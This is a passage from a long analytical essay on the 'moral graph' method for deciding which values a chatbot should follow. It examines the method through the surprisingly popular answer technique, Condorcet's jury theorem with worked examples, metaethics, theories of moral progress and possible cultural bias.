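But a minority can also be larger than people expect because its belief is eccentric. In a comment on *Surprising Popularity*, an Overcoming Bias post about the method, a reader raises the question of whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose that 10% of people believe it does and guess that 15% agree with them, while everyone else guesses 3%. The average prediction is about 4%, which is less than the actual 10%, so the method would give "yes" as the answer. Medical trials can expose this mistake, but there is no comparable test for a fringe moral belief.

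The model also works only if people's opinions depend on the facts. Fewer people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania than would if it were, because some learned about Harrisburg at school. Similarly, fewer Americans might call curiosity wiser than discipline if it weren't, provided people form moral opinions by noticing what goes well in their lives. But if they absorb the fashion of their time, 80% would favor curiosity either way, and a gap between votes and predictions would show only that people misjudge their neighbors. The method can't establish that votes track wisdom, because it relies on that assumption.

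Prelec and colleagues point out that their method can be applied to questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy, but they measured its accuracy on questions with known answers. The post on Overcoming Bias suggests applying the method to the morality of abortion, but warns that people paid for good predictions will look for whichever answer is easiest to coordinate on. That answer will be the truth only if finding the truth is the easiest way to coordinate, and on abortion it is much easier to repeat what your party thinks.

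A more mundane problem is that participants may have no idea what strangers think about discipline and curiosity. The economist Aurelien Baillon told MIT that if everyone guesses an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer.

### Judges with a track record

Forecasters often give more weight to people who have been right before. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) note in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* that this requires earlier questions with known outcomes, which are often unavailable. They instead identify experts from people's predictions of others' forecasts, and their method outperformed the alternatives on 500 yes-or-no problems. Those problems had checkable answers, though, so we can't tell from the results whether the method would find people with good moral judgment.

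The definition of "wiser" suggests a way for participants to earn a track record. Researchers could recruit parents who are about to try the curiosity approach, and have participants predict which parents will still rely on discipline a year later. The participants who predicted best would then get more weight in other comparisons. This would be slow, and it would give credit for predicting that a parent will simply stop caring about discipline, even though such a change isn't a gain in wisdom. But it would measure accuracy by something other than agreement with other participants.

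A quicker test would be to run the whole process on a question we can already answer. For example, students usually remember more in the long run if they test themselves than if they reread their notes, although rereading often feels more effective. Participants could read stories about students who switched from rereading to self-testing, and about others who switched the opposite way. If the arrow pointed towards rereading, we would have little reason to trust the process on harder questions. An arrow towards self-testing would at least show that the process can overcome a popular mistake of this kind.

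### Asking about preference as well

Researchers who study preferences have an easier task, because they can check their results against what people prefer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) collected explicit criteria that explain why people prefer one chatbot reply to another, then confirmed that scores based on these criteria predict human rankings not used to build the scores. The moral graph is supposed to capture something other than preference, so predicting people's rankings would not validate it. But the trial did not test whether wisdom judgments differ from preferences.

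The obvious check is to have the same people say which value they prefer and which is wiser. Imagine two groups of 200 participants:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer curiosity and judge it wiser | 110 | 155 |
| Prefer curiosity but don't judge it wiser | 10 | 5 |
| Prefer discipline but judge curiosity wiser | 50 | 5 |
| Prefer discipline and don't judge curiosity wiser | 30 | 35 |

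In each group, 160 people (80%) judge curiosity wiser, so the graph would contain the same arrow. But 63% of those who prefer discipline in the first group judge curiosity wiser, compared with 13% in the second, so people in the first group are clearly doing more than reporting which value they prefer.

The second group is harder to interpret, since people may prefer curiosity because they think it is wiser. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by asking about preference a week before participants read the story. The delay would also make participants less likely to match their two answers just to seem consistent.

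A study of a related question gives some reason to expect that preferences matter. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, had 803 Americans read about people whose beliefs or behavior had changed, for instance from atheist to religious or from sexist to egalitarian. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from the person's "true self":

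| | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative participants | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups saw more of the true self in changes towards their own politics, even though the instructions described someone different from them in almost every way. Participants also gave somewhat higher ratings to changes they thought fit social norms (correlations of 0.10 to 0.30). "True self" doesn't mean the same as "wiser", and the Austrian studies of wisdom found that people expect a wise person to differ from them in some respects. But Lee and Feldman's participants were judging a stranger's change of values, as participants in the moral graph trial did, and their own values affected their ratings.

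Researchers should also have participants predict how others will vote, even if they don't use the surprisingly popular method. Someone who prefers discipline but judges curiosity wiser may have recognized a better value, or may just know that thoughtful people are supposed to favor curiosity. If such participants judge curiosity wiser mainly when they expect most others to do the same, they are probably reporting its reputation.

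## When do more judges make the verdict more reliable?

Klingefjord and colleagues want a moral graph to contain better values when more people help build it. New participants could help by adding values that nobody else has, or by making the judgments between existing values more reliable. The second idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and that its accuracy approaches certainty as the group gets larger.

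### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote between two options. One option is correct, and each person has the same probability p of choosing it. If their votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Take three people who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than each person alone. Larger groups do much better, but only if their members beat chance:

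| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voters who meet these conditions behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. Even a slight weighting makes the majority reliable if there are many voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than once in seven billion decisions. No real electorate is that reliable, so they conclude that something must be wrong with the premises.

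If the premises did hold for wisdom judgments, the trial would have needed more people. The average arrow received fewer than 15 votes, so if each participant were right 60% of the time, the vote would be wrong on at least a fifth of the pairs. With 101 votes per arrow, this would fall to about 2%. For 100 arrows, that would take roughly 3,400 participants judging three stories each.

The theorem assumes two options, but participants in the trial could also answer "not sure" and perhaps call the new value a parallel concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a similar result holds for several options if each person is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose 40% correctly answer "wiser", 25% see a parallel concern, 20% answer "less wise" and 15% are unsure. The most common answer is correct, but the moral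 graph would leave out the arrow because an arrow requires a majority.

### Is there a fact to be right about?

Dietrich and Spiekermann require the correct answer to be a fact that the votes don't determine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this could be a standard that a society constructed for itself before the vote, so the requirement doesn't commit anyone to moral facts that hold whatever people think. The definition of "wiser" supplies a suitable fact, namely whether someone who has learned to choose by curiosity still needs discipline.

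Participants must also be answering a question about that fact. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, compares ways of asking about British membership of the European Union. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain suggests a question about their wishes, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" suggests a question about a fact. The 2016 referendum asked whether the country "should" remain, which could be read either way. "Did this person become wiser?" is closer to "better" than to "prefer", so the wording helps the method. But if a participant takes it as a question about her taste, her vote is not evidence of whether the narrator still needs discipline.

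The definition also concerns a particular person, so curiosity could be wiser for one parent and not for another. Some versions of the theorem cover this case, in which each voter judges what is correct for herself. Suppose that curiosity is wiser for 70% of parents, and that each parent judges her own case correctly 80% of the time. Then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of parents vote for curiosity, and a large vote correctly reveals that it is wiser for most of them. For the other 30%, the arrow points the wrong way. More votes would confirm the arrow without identifying these parents, unless the contexts happened to separate them from the rest.

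Opinions can also change the fact they are about. The talk *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2011) gives the example of a predicted bank run, which may happen because people predicted it. Similarly, if most Americans decide that curiosity is wiser, schools may start rewarding it instead of discipline. Children would then need discipline less, so the majority would be right partly because its opinion changed what schools reward.

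Suppose instead that "wiser" has no independent standard and means only what most Americans would call wiser. The theorem still applies, but it now gives the chance that a sample's majority matches the country's. If 60% of Americans would answer yes to a story, a randomly chosen American has a 60% chance of giving the majority's answer, and a sample of 101 has a 98% chance of revealing which answer that is. The numbers are the same as in the table, but the 60% is now each judge's chance of agreeing with most Americans rather than of being right. Without an independent standard, we can therefore use the theorem to work out how many people to ask if we want to know what the country thinks, but not to find out whether that opinion reflects any further fact about which value is wiser.

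### Do people beat chance on moral comparisons?

Someone guessing between two answers should be right half the time, but people who rely on the same misleading source can do worse. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, doubt that we can settle in general whether people more often do better or worse than guessing, and suggest working backwards from the result of a vote. If a large number of independent and equally competent people split 60 to 40, each of them had either about a 60% or about a 40% chance of being right, and we have to decide which is more believable. If we think well of our fellow citizens, we will trust a 70% majority more than a 51% one, because it is harder to believe that people are right only 30% of the time than 49% of the time.

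Two Swiss referendums show how badly this charitable assumption can fail. In 1959, about two-thirds of the men who voted rejected national voting rights for women. In 1971, about two-thirds accepted them. If it was right for women to have the vote in both years, the average voter had about a one-third chance of being right the first time and a two-thirds chance the second time. With hundreds of thousands of independent voters, the theorem implies that the mistake of 1959 was as certain as the correct decision of 1971. A higher turnout of similar men in 1959 would have made the mistake even more certain.

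Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many parts of the world, and most people with the power to end it accepted it. Enslaved people had no say, just as Swiss women had no vote in either referendum, although both groups were in the best position to notice what was wrong. Majorities seem especially likely to do worse than chance when they benefit from a mistake and leave out the people it harms. In the homework case, children are the most affected, and they presumably had no vote on whether discipline or curiosity is wiser.

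These examples don't show that people usually do worse than chance. We remember them because the mistakes were so terrible. Many moral comparisons are easy, and nearly everyone would agree that a manager who stops humiliating his employees has learned something. In a random sample of everyday comparisons, most people might get most of them right. But the trial deliberately used divisive cases, and people can be bad at those even if they are very good at moral comparisons in general.

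Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a theoretical reason to expect competence. Incompetence should be unstable, because a person who learns that she is usually wrong can reverse her answers. This works for someone whose rain forecasts are wrong 70% of the time, because she can check them against the weather. The Swiss voters of 1959 had no such check on their answers, and neither do participants who judge transition stories.

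The philosopher David Estlund raises another problem for the competence premise. One option in a vote may be much more specific than the other, and people find it hard to recognize a very specific truth. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustration, hardly anyone would believe that your breakfast contained exactly 139 corn flakes, even if it did. A wisdom upgrade is also specific, since the new value has to make the old one unnecessary, whereas a "no" covers everything else. A careful participant might therefore reject most proposed upgrades, including the real ones.

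Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that people can still be right most of the time, because the specific option is rarely the correct one. This is less reassuring for the moral graph, because GPT-4 selected pairs as likely upgrades. If it selected well, the specific option was often correct. The persuasive stories may have offset participants' caution, but then the right answers came from the stories rather than from participants' ability to recognize upgrades.

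Even if everyone beats chance, adding people can make a small group worse. Suppose that a mother who has lived by both discipline and curiosity judges such stories correctly 80% of the time. Two less experienced people, each right 60% of the time, join her, and the three decide by majority:

0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6² ≈ 74%

The two others can now outvote her when she is right. They would need ten more people like themselves before the majority did better than she does alone. Giving more competent people more weight in the vote would avoid this loss, but would require knowing who they are.

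### Do readers of the same story judge independently?

Participants in the trial judged the stories on their own, so they could not copy each other's answers. But for their votes to be independent in the sense the theorem requires, one person's mistake must also not make the next person's more likely. Anything that influences both people can break this condition.

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists all see the same balance sheets, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one of them wrongly predicts growth, the others probably will too. Readers of a transition story have even more in common, because everything they know about the narrator comes from the same two cards and the same 110 words.

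Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by holding the shared causes fixed. People who read the same story then differ only in private ways, such as how tired they are or how their own parents treated them, and we can reasonably treat these differences as independent. But we can no longer assume that people do better than chance on every story, because some stories mislead most of their readers.

The two researchers prove a new jury theorem for this situation. Larger groups are still more reliable if helpful problems are at least as common as equally misleading ones. For example, problems on which people are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 30% of the time. But accuracy now approaches the share of problems on which people beat chance, plus half the share on which they match chance, rather than 100%. If people beat chance on 80% of problems and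 do worse than chance on the other 20%, even an infinitely large group is right only 80% of the time.

The effect is easy to see with transition stories. Suppose that 80% of stories are helpful, and that each reader of a helpful story has a 70% chance of judging correctly. The other 20% are misleading, and their readers have only a 30% chance. A single reader of a random story is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. What happens in a group depends on whether its members read the same story about a given pair of values:

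| Number of readers | Each reads a separately written story | All read the same story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

When each reader has a different story, the misleading stories affect only a minority of readers, who are outvoted. But a single story shared by all the readers helps or misleads the whole group, so going from 101 to 1,001 readers doesn't make the verdict more reliable. If that story is misleading, about 700 of the 1,001 will agree on the wrong answer, and the arrow will look as well supported as a correct one.

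Adding judges can even make the verdict less reliable if the condition about helpful and misleading problems fails. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all problems are easy, and each person gets them right 99% of the time. The other half are slightly misleading, and each person gets them right 49% of the time. One person is right 74% of the time on average, but a group of 1,001 is right only about 63% of the time, and a huge group only 50%. On a slightly misleading problem, an individual does almost as well as a coin toss, but the majority of a very large group will almost certainly be wrong. We don't know whether wisdom judgments meet the condition, because nobody has measured how often people get them right.

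A very large majority can therefore be a warning sign. In 1964, only two US senators voted against the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorized military action in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund doubt that senators are almost always right, or almost always wrong, about such questions. They think it more plausible that the senators all relied on President Johnson's fabrications. Similarly, if nearly every reader accepts a transition story, we should ask whether they all recognized the same improvement or all believed the same narrator.

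### Should a moral majority persuade us?

The dispute over Condorcet's theorem belongs to a larger debate about epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is valuable partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann use the theorem to defend this view. They reinterpret independence and competence so that the theorem applies more widely, and consider which political institutions would make the best use of it. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2020), they argue that democratic institutions tend to get things right under practical conditions of competence, independence and sincerity.

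Sincerity means voting for what you believe is correct. A participant who wants ChatGPT to discourage abortion might reject a story about someone who gives up a strict religious value, even if she thinks the narrator became wiser. If people on one side of an issue do this more often than people on the other, their votes will distort the graph, and recruiting more participants won't correct it.

Estlund agrees with Goodin and Spiekermann about more than his criticism of Condorcet's theorem might suggest. His *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* starts from the assumption that some political choices are objectively better than others, and his *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* argues that democracy's value rests partly on applying intelligence to such choices. But he calls the theorem "too shaky a basis" for this argument because he doubts that voters are competent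 in the way it requires. So he mainly disputes the idea that counting votes is what makes democracy intelligent.

His doubts are especially serious for wisdom judgments. Before an election, voters can usually hear from rival parties, read different newspapers and argue with their neighbors. These can mislead them, but can also expose mistakes. By contrast, participants in the trial read one story in favor of one change. If Goodin and Spiekermann are right about elections, it may be because elections come with institutions that the moral graph doesn't have.

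Some epistemic democrats worry that discussion destroys the independence that makes a vote reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that this objection loses its force once we hold shared causes fixed. Discussion gives people more evidence in common, but it usually makes them better judges of the problem. It can also spread errors, though less easily if the group includes people who know different things. For the moral graph, this suggests letting parents who have tried discipline tell the others what the story leaves out, and then having everyone vote privately.

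### More readers or more stories?

Recruiting more participants helps with mistakes that differ from person to person, because with enough votes these mostly cancel out. One reader may miss a sentence, another may be in a bad mood, and a third may be influenced by memories of a bad astronomy teacher. A larger sample would also make it easier to compare groups, such as parents and people without children, and so to notice some shared errors. But it would not correct an error that nearly all participants share.

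Suppose that researchers can afford 1,000 votes on a pair of values. In the earlier example, giving everyone the same story leads to the right answer 80% of the time. If the researchers instead divide the readers evenly among five separately written stories, the majority will almost always be right when at least three of the five are helpful. That happens with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 94%

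Condorcet's theorem applies here too, with the stories as the jurors. As before, the stories must not all mislead for the same reason. Five stories by GPT-4 would share its leanings, so the researchers would do better to use different language models and human writers, including people who have lived by discipline and people who have lived by curiosity.

They could also make each story less misleading, for instance by showing a rival story beside it. If this turned half of the misleading comparisons into helpful ones, the ceiling would rise from 80% to 90% without adding participants. Even these changes would not correct an assumption that nearly all Americans share, because most of the writers and readers would hold it too.

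## What does the method assume about moral progress?

Suppose that a large and careful vote confirmed every arrow in the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the graph as "a map of moral learning", and it would deserve that description only if four further assumptions hold:

- Some changes of values are improvements.
- People can recognize an improvement by comparing two values, without knowing which values are finally correct.
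- The two values in a pair aim at a shared good.
- Small improvements add up to movement in one direction.

### Testing the assumptions

Few people deny in practice that values can improve. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a society that goes from accepting slavery to rejecting it. Hardly anyone would see this as just a change in taste, like a nation switching from tea to coffee.

Progress usually means more than a better result. In *Moral Progress*, Musschenga and Meynen (2021) count a change as progress only if the later state is better overall and causally linked to the earlier one. An architect who changes a design at random and happens to end up with a better house has not made progress in designing it. An edge stands for something narrower than overall improvement, because it concerns a single context. For example, a parent could become wiser about motivation but worse at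 comforting a child in distress.

Recent work on progress supports the idea that people can compare two values without a final standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes between "progress to" a goal and "progress from" a problem. Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, illustrates the difference with a hiker, who can tell whether she is getting closer to the summit only if she knows where it is. The people who developed the first punch-card systems, by contrast, did not have the laptop in mind. They solved the problem in front of them, and the solution led to new problems. Likewise, a parent can see that curiosity relieves the exhaustion that discipline caused without knowing the perfect way to raise a child.

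But this comparison depends on a standard. A monk who gets up at three every night to pray might see the narrator's exhaustion as a sign that the training was working. Participants need some view of what counts as a problem, though the method doesn't require a final standard.

The assumption of a shared good is harder to defend. The method uses it as a test to separate wisdom upgrades from shifts in focus. A slaveholder who cares about his family's honor and the good order of his estate might come to care about the dignity of the people he has enslaved. His new value doesn't serve honor or order more effectively. He has discovered that something else matters, so the test would count his change as a shift in focus and leave out one of the clearest cases of moral progress.

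GPT-4 could find a shared good between almost any two values by describing them more abstractly, for instance as both being about "living well with others". The test would then exclude almost nothing.

Klingefjord and colleagues also write that a wiser value may correct an "omission" in the old one. This fits the slaveholder better, since he left out the people he enslaved. But a parent who moves from curiosity to a healthy family environment could say curiosity left out the rest of the family, and participants did not count that move as a gain. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge which omissions matter, and the definition of "wiser" doesn't help with that.

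Even if every edge is an improvement, the improvements may not all lead in the same direction. Two parents might both give up exhausting discipline, one for curiosity and the other for family harmony, and neither would be ahead of the other.

A series of changes can also end where it began, even if each change solves a real problem. For example, a father gives up discipline because it wears everyone out. He tries curiosity, but nothing gets finished, so he returns to discipline. The Meaning Alignment Institute's software would not allow such a loop. Jaeggi's account suggests a way to avoid the loop, because she thinks of progress as accumulating experience. If the father now watches for signs that his son is worn out, he has not returned to the same value. The graph could show this as a new value above curiosity, provided that his new card mentions those signs.

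The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but local and non-linear. This view fits quite well with the moral graph's separate contexts, but less well with PageRank, which puts all the values in a context on one scale, whether or not they lie on the same path.

### What would an edge be evidence of?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main views interpret the same arrow differently:

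| View | What an edge is | What would make it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Evidence of a moral fact | The fact is different |
| Constructivism | The outcome of a suitable procedure | The procedure was unsuitable |
| Expressivism | An attitude that many participants share | The attitude would not survive their own reflection |
| Relativism | A report on one community's standards | The community's standards favor the other value |

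Realists think there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion. The realist Michael Huemer, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, points to the sharp decline of torture, slavery, war and colonialism over recent centuries. These changes all fit liberal values, and he thinks the best explanation is that those values are true. One could argue the same way from the agreement among participants in the trial, but that agreement has simpler explanations, including a shared culture and a persuasive story.

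Realists also disagree about how people discover moral truths. Peter Singer thinks we discover them by using reason to get past our feelings, customs and group loyalties. On his view, the narrator's happy evening with astronomy books is mostly a distraction. Thomas Nagel thinks people could always have discovered some moral truths by reasoning, such as the wrongness of absolute domination. He thinks they could discover others, such as the case for freedom of expression, only after they developed modern ideas about the individual and the state. If Nagel is right, there may be wisdom upgrades that nobody alive today can recognize.

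**Constructivists** think that a suitable procedure makes a moral claim correct. They could use Kitcher's, in which everyone affected discusses the matter with full information and mutual sympathy. Participants in the trial, by contrast, read alone and finished quickly. A constructivist might still treat an edge as a guess about the result of a better procedure.

Expressivists think that someone who calls curiosity wiser is expressing approval of the change, not describing a fact. They usually answer the worry that this leaves no room for learning by pointing out that we also have attitudes about how to form attitudes. For example, a woman who dislikes opinions formed under flattery can regard some of her own as mistakes. An edge could therefore record learning if participants would still approve of the change after considering how they came to approve of it.

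For **relativists**, an edge is correct at most for the community that produced it. Members of that community can still learn by noticing that they were not living up to their own standards. But a relativist can't say that the community's standards have improved, except by those same standards.

The claim that the graph records learning has its strongest meaning under realism and constructivism. To support it, a realist needs evidence that votes track the facts, and a constructivist needs a better procedure than the one used in the trial.

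Klingefjord and colleagues don't choose between these views, and their software would work the same way under all of them. Their claim that more participants should produce wiser values is less neutral, because a relativist can take it to mean only that more participants give a better picture of local opinion.

### How theories of social progress would test an edge

Some philosophers study how the values of whole societies improve. Most of them accept the end of slavery as a clear example, which makes it useful for comparison.

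In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how we can recognize progress without assuming that our own side is right. She proposes examining how a moral change came about. If people reached a new norm by reducing bias or by trying out different ways of living, we have reason to think the norm is an improvement.

The people a norm harms matter here because they notice what others overlook. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery, when each society had to work out what free labor meant in practice. Freed people fought over the terms, and in all three countries they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted them based on abstract moral arguments.

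In the homework case, Anderson would want to hear from children, and to see what happened in families that tried both approaches. She would also be suspicious of how the method handles conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks power makes people morally blind, and that it often takes protest or even violent resistance to make them reflect. The moral graph leaves out comparisons on which participants remain divided, which in 1800 would probably have included a comparison between a slaveholder's values and an abolitionist's.

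Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that there are several kinds of moral progress, none of which reduces to the others. They pay particular attention to inclusion, as when people extend human rights to everyone or start to give weight to the interests of animals. They also count better moral concepts, better motivation, a better understanding of the virtues, and no longer condemning harmless behavior.

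The moral graph does not capture all of this variety. A man who stops condemning his gay neighbors may drop a concern without replacing it with a wiser one. The graph can't show this change because every arrow must lead to another value. The method also records only what people think is important. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) distinguishes such "narrow" progress in attitudes from "wide" progress in conditions, such as a fall in child mortality.

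Kitcher looks for a problem that someone resents and a solution that everyone affected would accept under ideal conditions. Transition stories fit the first half fairly well because they usually begin with trouble. But the narrator's trouble is private, whereas Kitcher is mainly interested in people who disregard the interests of others.

Jaeggi is less interested in whether a society solves its problems than in whether it gets better at solving them. If crops fail for lack of rain, she calls the food shortage a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no storehouses, it has a second-order problem, because something is preventing it from learning. For Jaeggi, progress means overcoming second-order problems.

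A parent whose son won't do his homework has a first-order problem. If the parent responds to every failure with another rule and never asks whether rules help, the parent also has a second-order problem. Appealing to the son's curiosity instead, for example with documentaries, might solve the first problem. The second would remain if the parent then responded to every failure with another documentary and never asked whether documentaries help.

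| Account | What it looks for | End of slavery | Discipline → curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Those affected expose a bias, or people test the change in practice | Enslaved and freed people contested slavery and its replacement | The sample left out children, and nobody tested the change |
| Buchanan and Powell | Any of several kinds of improvement, including inclusion | People gained a moral standing that others had denied them | Perhaps a better understanding of a virtue |
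| Kitcher | A solution to a resented problem that all affected could accept | Enslaved people resented their situation | The narrator feels better, but the son's view is missing |
| Jaeggi | A greater ability to deal with later problems | Depends on whether society also became better at noticing domination | The story ends before the next problem |

The homework example does poorly on these tests partly because it is a small matter, and people can find out that astronomy is fun without a social movement. The tests matter more when a value affects people with less power than the person who holds it, as in raising children, managing employees or treating prisoners.

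Jaeggi's test may suit the whole process better than a single edge. The test would then be whether the people affected by a winning value can report any trouble it causes, and whether the graph changes in response. Klingefjord and colleagues want people to be able to update the graph over time, but a single trial couldn't show how well this works.

### Improvement without a list of better values

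Edelman and colleagues give the fullest defense of the idea that a method can recognize improvement without deciding in advance which values are better. Their December 2025 paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, argues for aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. A chatbot that serves its company perfectly can still do harm if the company profits from keeping people hooked.

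They object to both preference rankings and free text because neither can distinguish someone who has reconsidered what matters from someone an app has manipulated. They propose richer descriptions, which they call thick models of value, and suggest several ways to limit what counts as a value. One is to require that a value be a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" over another.

The proposed signs of moral progress are general and don't specify which values are better. For personal values, the signs are the same correcting and balancing that the moral graph relies on. A better norm, meaning a shared rule, might help a group reach outcomes that are better for its members. The change must be an improvement from the point of view of the person who holds the value, or of the moral community.

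This could not be a strict requirement for every value, because a chain of improvements has to start somewhere. The two points of view can also conflict. An abolitionist in a slaveholding town sees her change of mind as progress, while her neighbors see it as betrayal. When Edelman and colleagues discuss slavery, they say that more general moral principles support the change. This is plausible, but it goes beyond what the town would have accepted.

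Jaeggi's theory has the same ambition, and it has met strong criticism. She judges social change by how it happens rather than by what it achieves. *De-substantiation of Problems* objects that this leaves the idea of progress "entirely hollowed out". Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, argues that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. The Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference used what they had learned to solve the problem of how to murder millions of people. Conversely, legalizing gay marriage was progress because it gave more people access to something good, whether or not society became better at solving problems.

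Jaeggi can answer that the Nazis improved their methods while shutting out any experience that might have made them question their aims. She counts fascism as regression for this kind of reason. But we can't say which experiences they should have been open to without assuming that their victims' suffering matters. Her standard seems to work because readers make that assumption themselves.

The signs of improvement that Edelman and colleagues propose have a similar weakness. A gang member who is often torn between loyalty and courage, both of which he values, might come to live by a code of honor that specifies when to stand by a friend and when to take revenge alone. The code is more comprehensive than either value and settles conflicts between them, and he sees it as part of living well. He has improved by these signs, even though he is now more dangerous.

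The moral graph has a defense that a purely formal theory lacks, because most participants would presumably deny that the gang member became wiser, and his code would not win. The designers specify the form of an improvement and leave the moral judgment to the participants. This lets the designers stay neutral on many questions, but the finished graph isn't neutral because it contains the participants' moral views. Buchanan and Powell are more open about relying on moral views. As Sauer points out, they assume a broadly liberal morality when they classify some changes as progress.

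Sauer suggests a test, which he traces to John Stuart Mill, of asking people who have tried both options which they prefer. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. To apply this test to the moral graph, researchers could look for parents who have lived by both discipline and curiosity, and count how many moved in each direction and stayed there. This would be better evidence than one narrator's contentment, but it would still require judgment. Sauer compares moral progress to giving up crystal meth, and many people who quit a drug return to it without having learned that it is good for them.

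### Does the format favor some moralities?

Before participants judge anything, the method assumes that a value can be described by what people attend to. This suits people who think about morality in terms of character and sensitivity better than it suits others. A strict utilitarian attends to whatever produces the most well-being, and would drop any habit of attention that stopped doing so. The method would treat most of what she attends to as merely a means. Someone who believes in absolute prohibitions may think the point of "Thou shalt not kill" is that it applies regardless of what you notice.

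A card can leave out what a participant believes, as the "Religious Adherence" card does. The participant behind it told the chatbot that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith, because she believed those religions were false. The chatbot explained that the card was about her own interactions with ChatGPT, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". But under the published card, ChatGPT should help "the user" adhere to "their religious beliefs", whatever these are. The card turns her claim that one religion is true into a concern for religious people in general, which is almost the opposite of what she said.

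A preference for learning can itself be partisan. *Functional Learning as an Ideology of Modern Society?* (Klement, 2025) analyzes Jaeggi's idea of learning as an ideology that could guide modern societies. People who think the highest achievement is to pass on a tradition unchanged would not describe their moral lives as a series of upgrades.

Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what people say, and to a type system, the part of a programming language that rejects certain errors before a program runs. But type systems also reject some programs that would have worked, and the format may likewise exclude some real moral convictions along with the slogans it is meant to keep out.

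Their better reply is that no method avoids this problem. There are infinitely many choices you could ask someone about, so even a survey of preferences relies on a theory of what matters. To find out whether a person values integrity, you must already know that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant. Edelman and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their assumptions openly. Their reply is a good argument against anyone who claims to have a neutral alternative, but it doesn't show that this format is the fairest.

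The trial provides some evidence that the format does not exclude people who start from a rule or a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and found no correlation between this rating and whether participants later felt that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. But people may approve of a card without foreseeing how a chatbot would apply it. A stricter test would be to show the participant behind "Religious Adherence" how a chatbot following her card answers a Muslim, and then ask her again whether the card expresses what she cares about.

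## Do the verdicts carry one culture's idea of progress?

The verdicts that the Meaning Alignment Institute and its researchers describe mostly point the same way. In each of these, the wiser value leaves more to a person's own interest, conscience or reflection:

| Less wise | Wiser |
|---|---|
| Inspiring discipline in a child | Igniting the child's curiosity |
| Adhering to one's religion | Growing through a personal relationship with one's faith |
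| Reading a list of viewpoints | Thinking critically about the viewpoints |
| Following one's intuition when confused | Engaging with the confusion |

These verdicts may follow the direction in which people learn, but they also match what many educated people in a liberal, individualistic country would expect moral learning to look like. Someone from a community that prizes obedience and tradition might reverse several of them.

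The pattern rests on a handful of the trial's 100 edges, which the researchers chose as illustrations, and even some of those are exceptions. Participants thought it wiser to help people find mentors than to give them a list of viewpoints, and they did not judge curiosity wiser than a healthy family environment. The full graph is public, so people from several countries could label each edge as leading towards self-direction, authority or neither, and count each kind.

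### From "Religious Adherence" to personal growth

The religious example is the most contentious. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. A language model rated this answer the most ideological in the abortion case. When the chatbot asked about her own decisions, she recalled her pregnancy scare in college and said that she now considers how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

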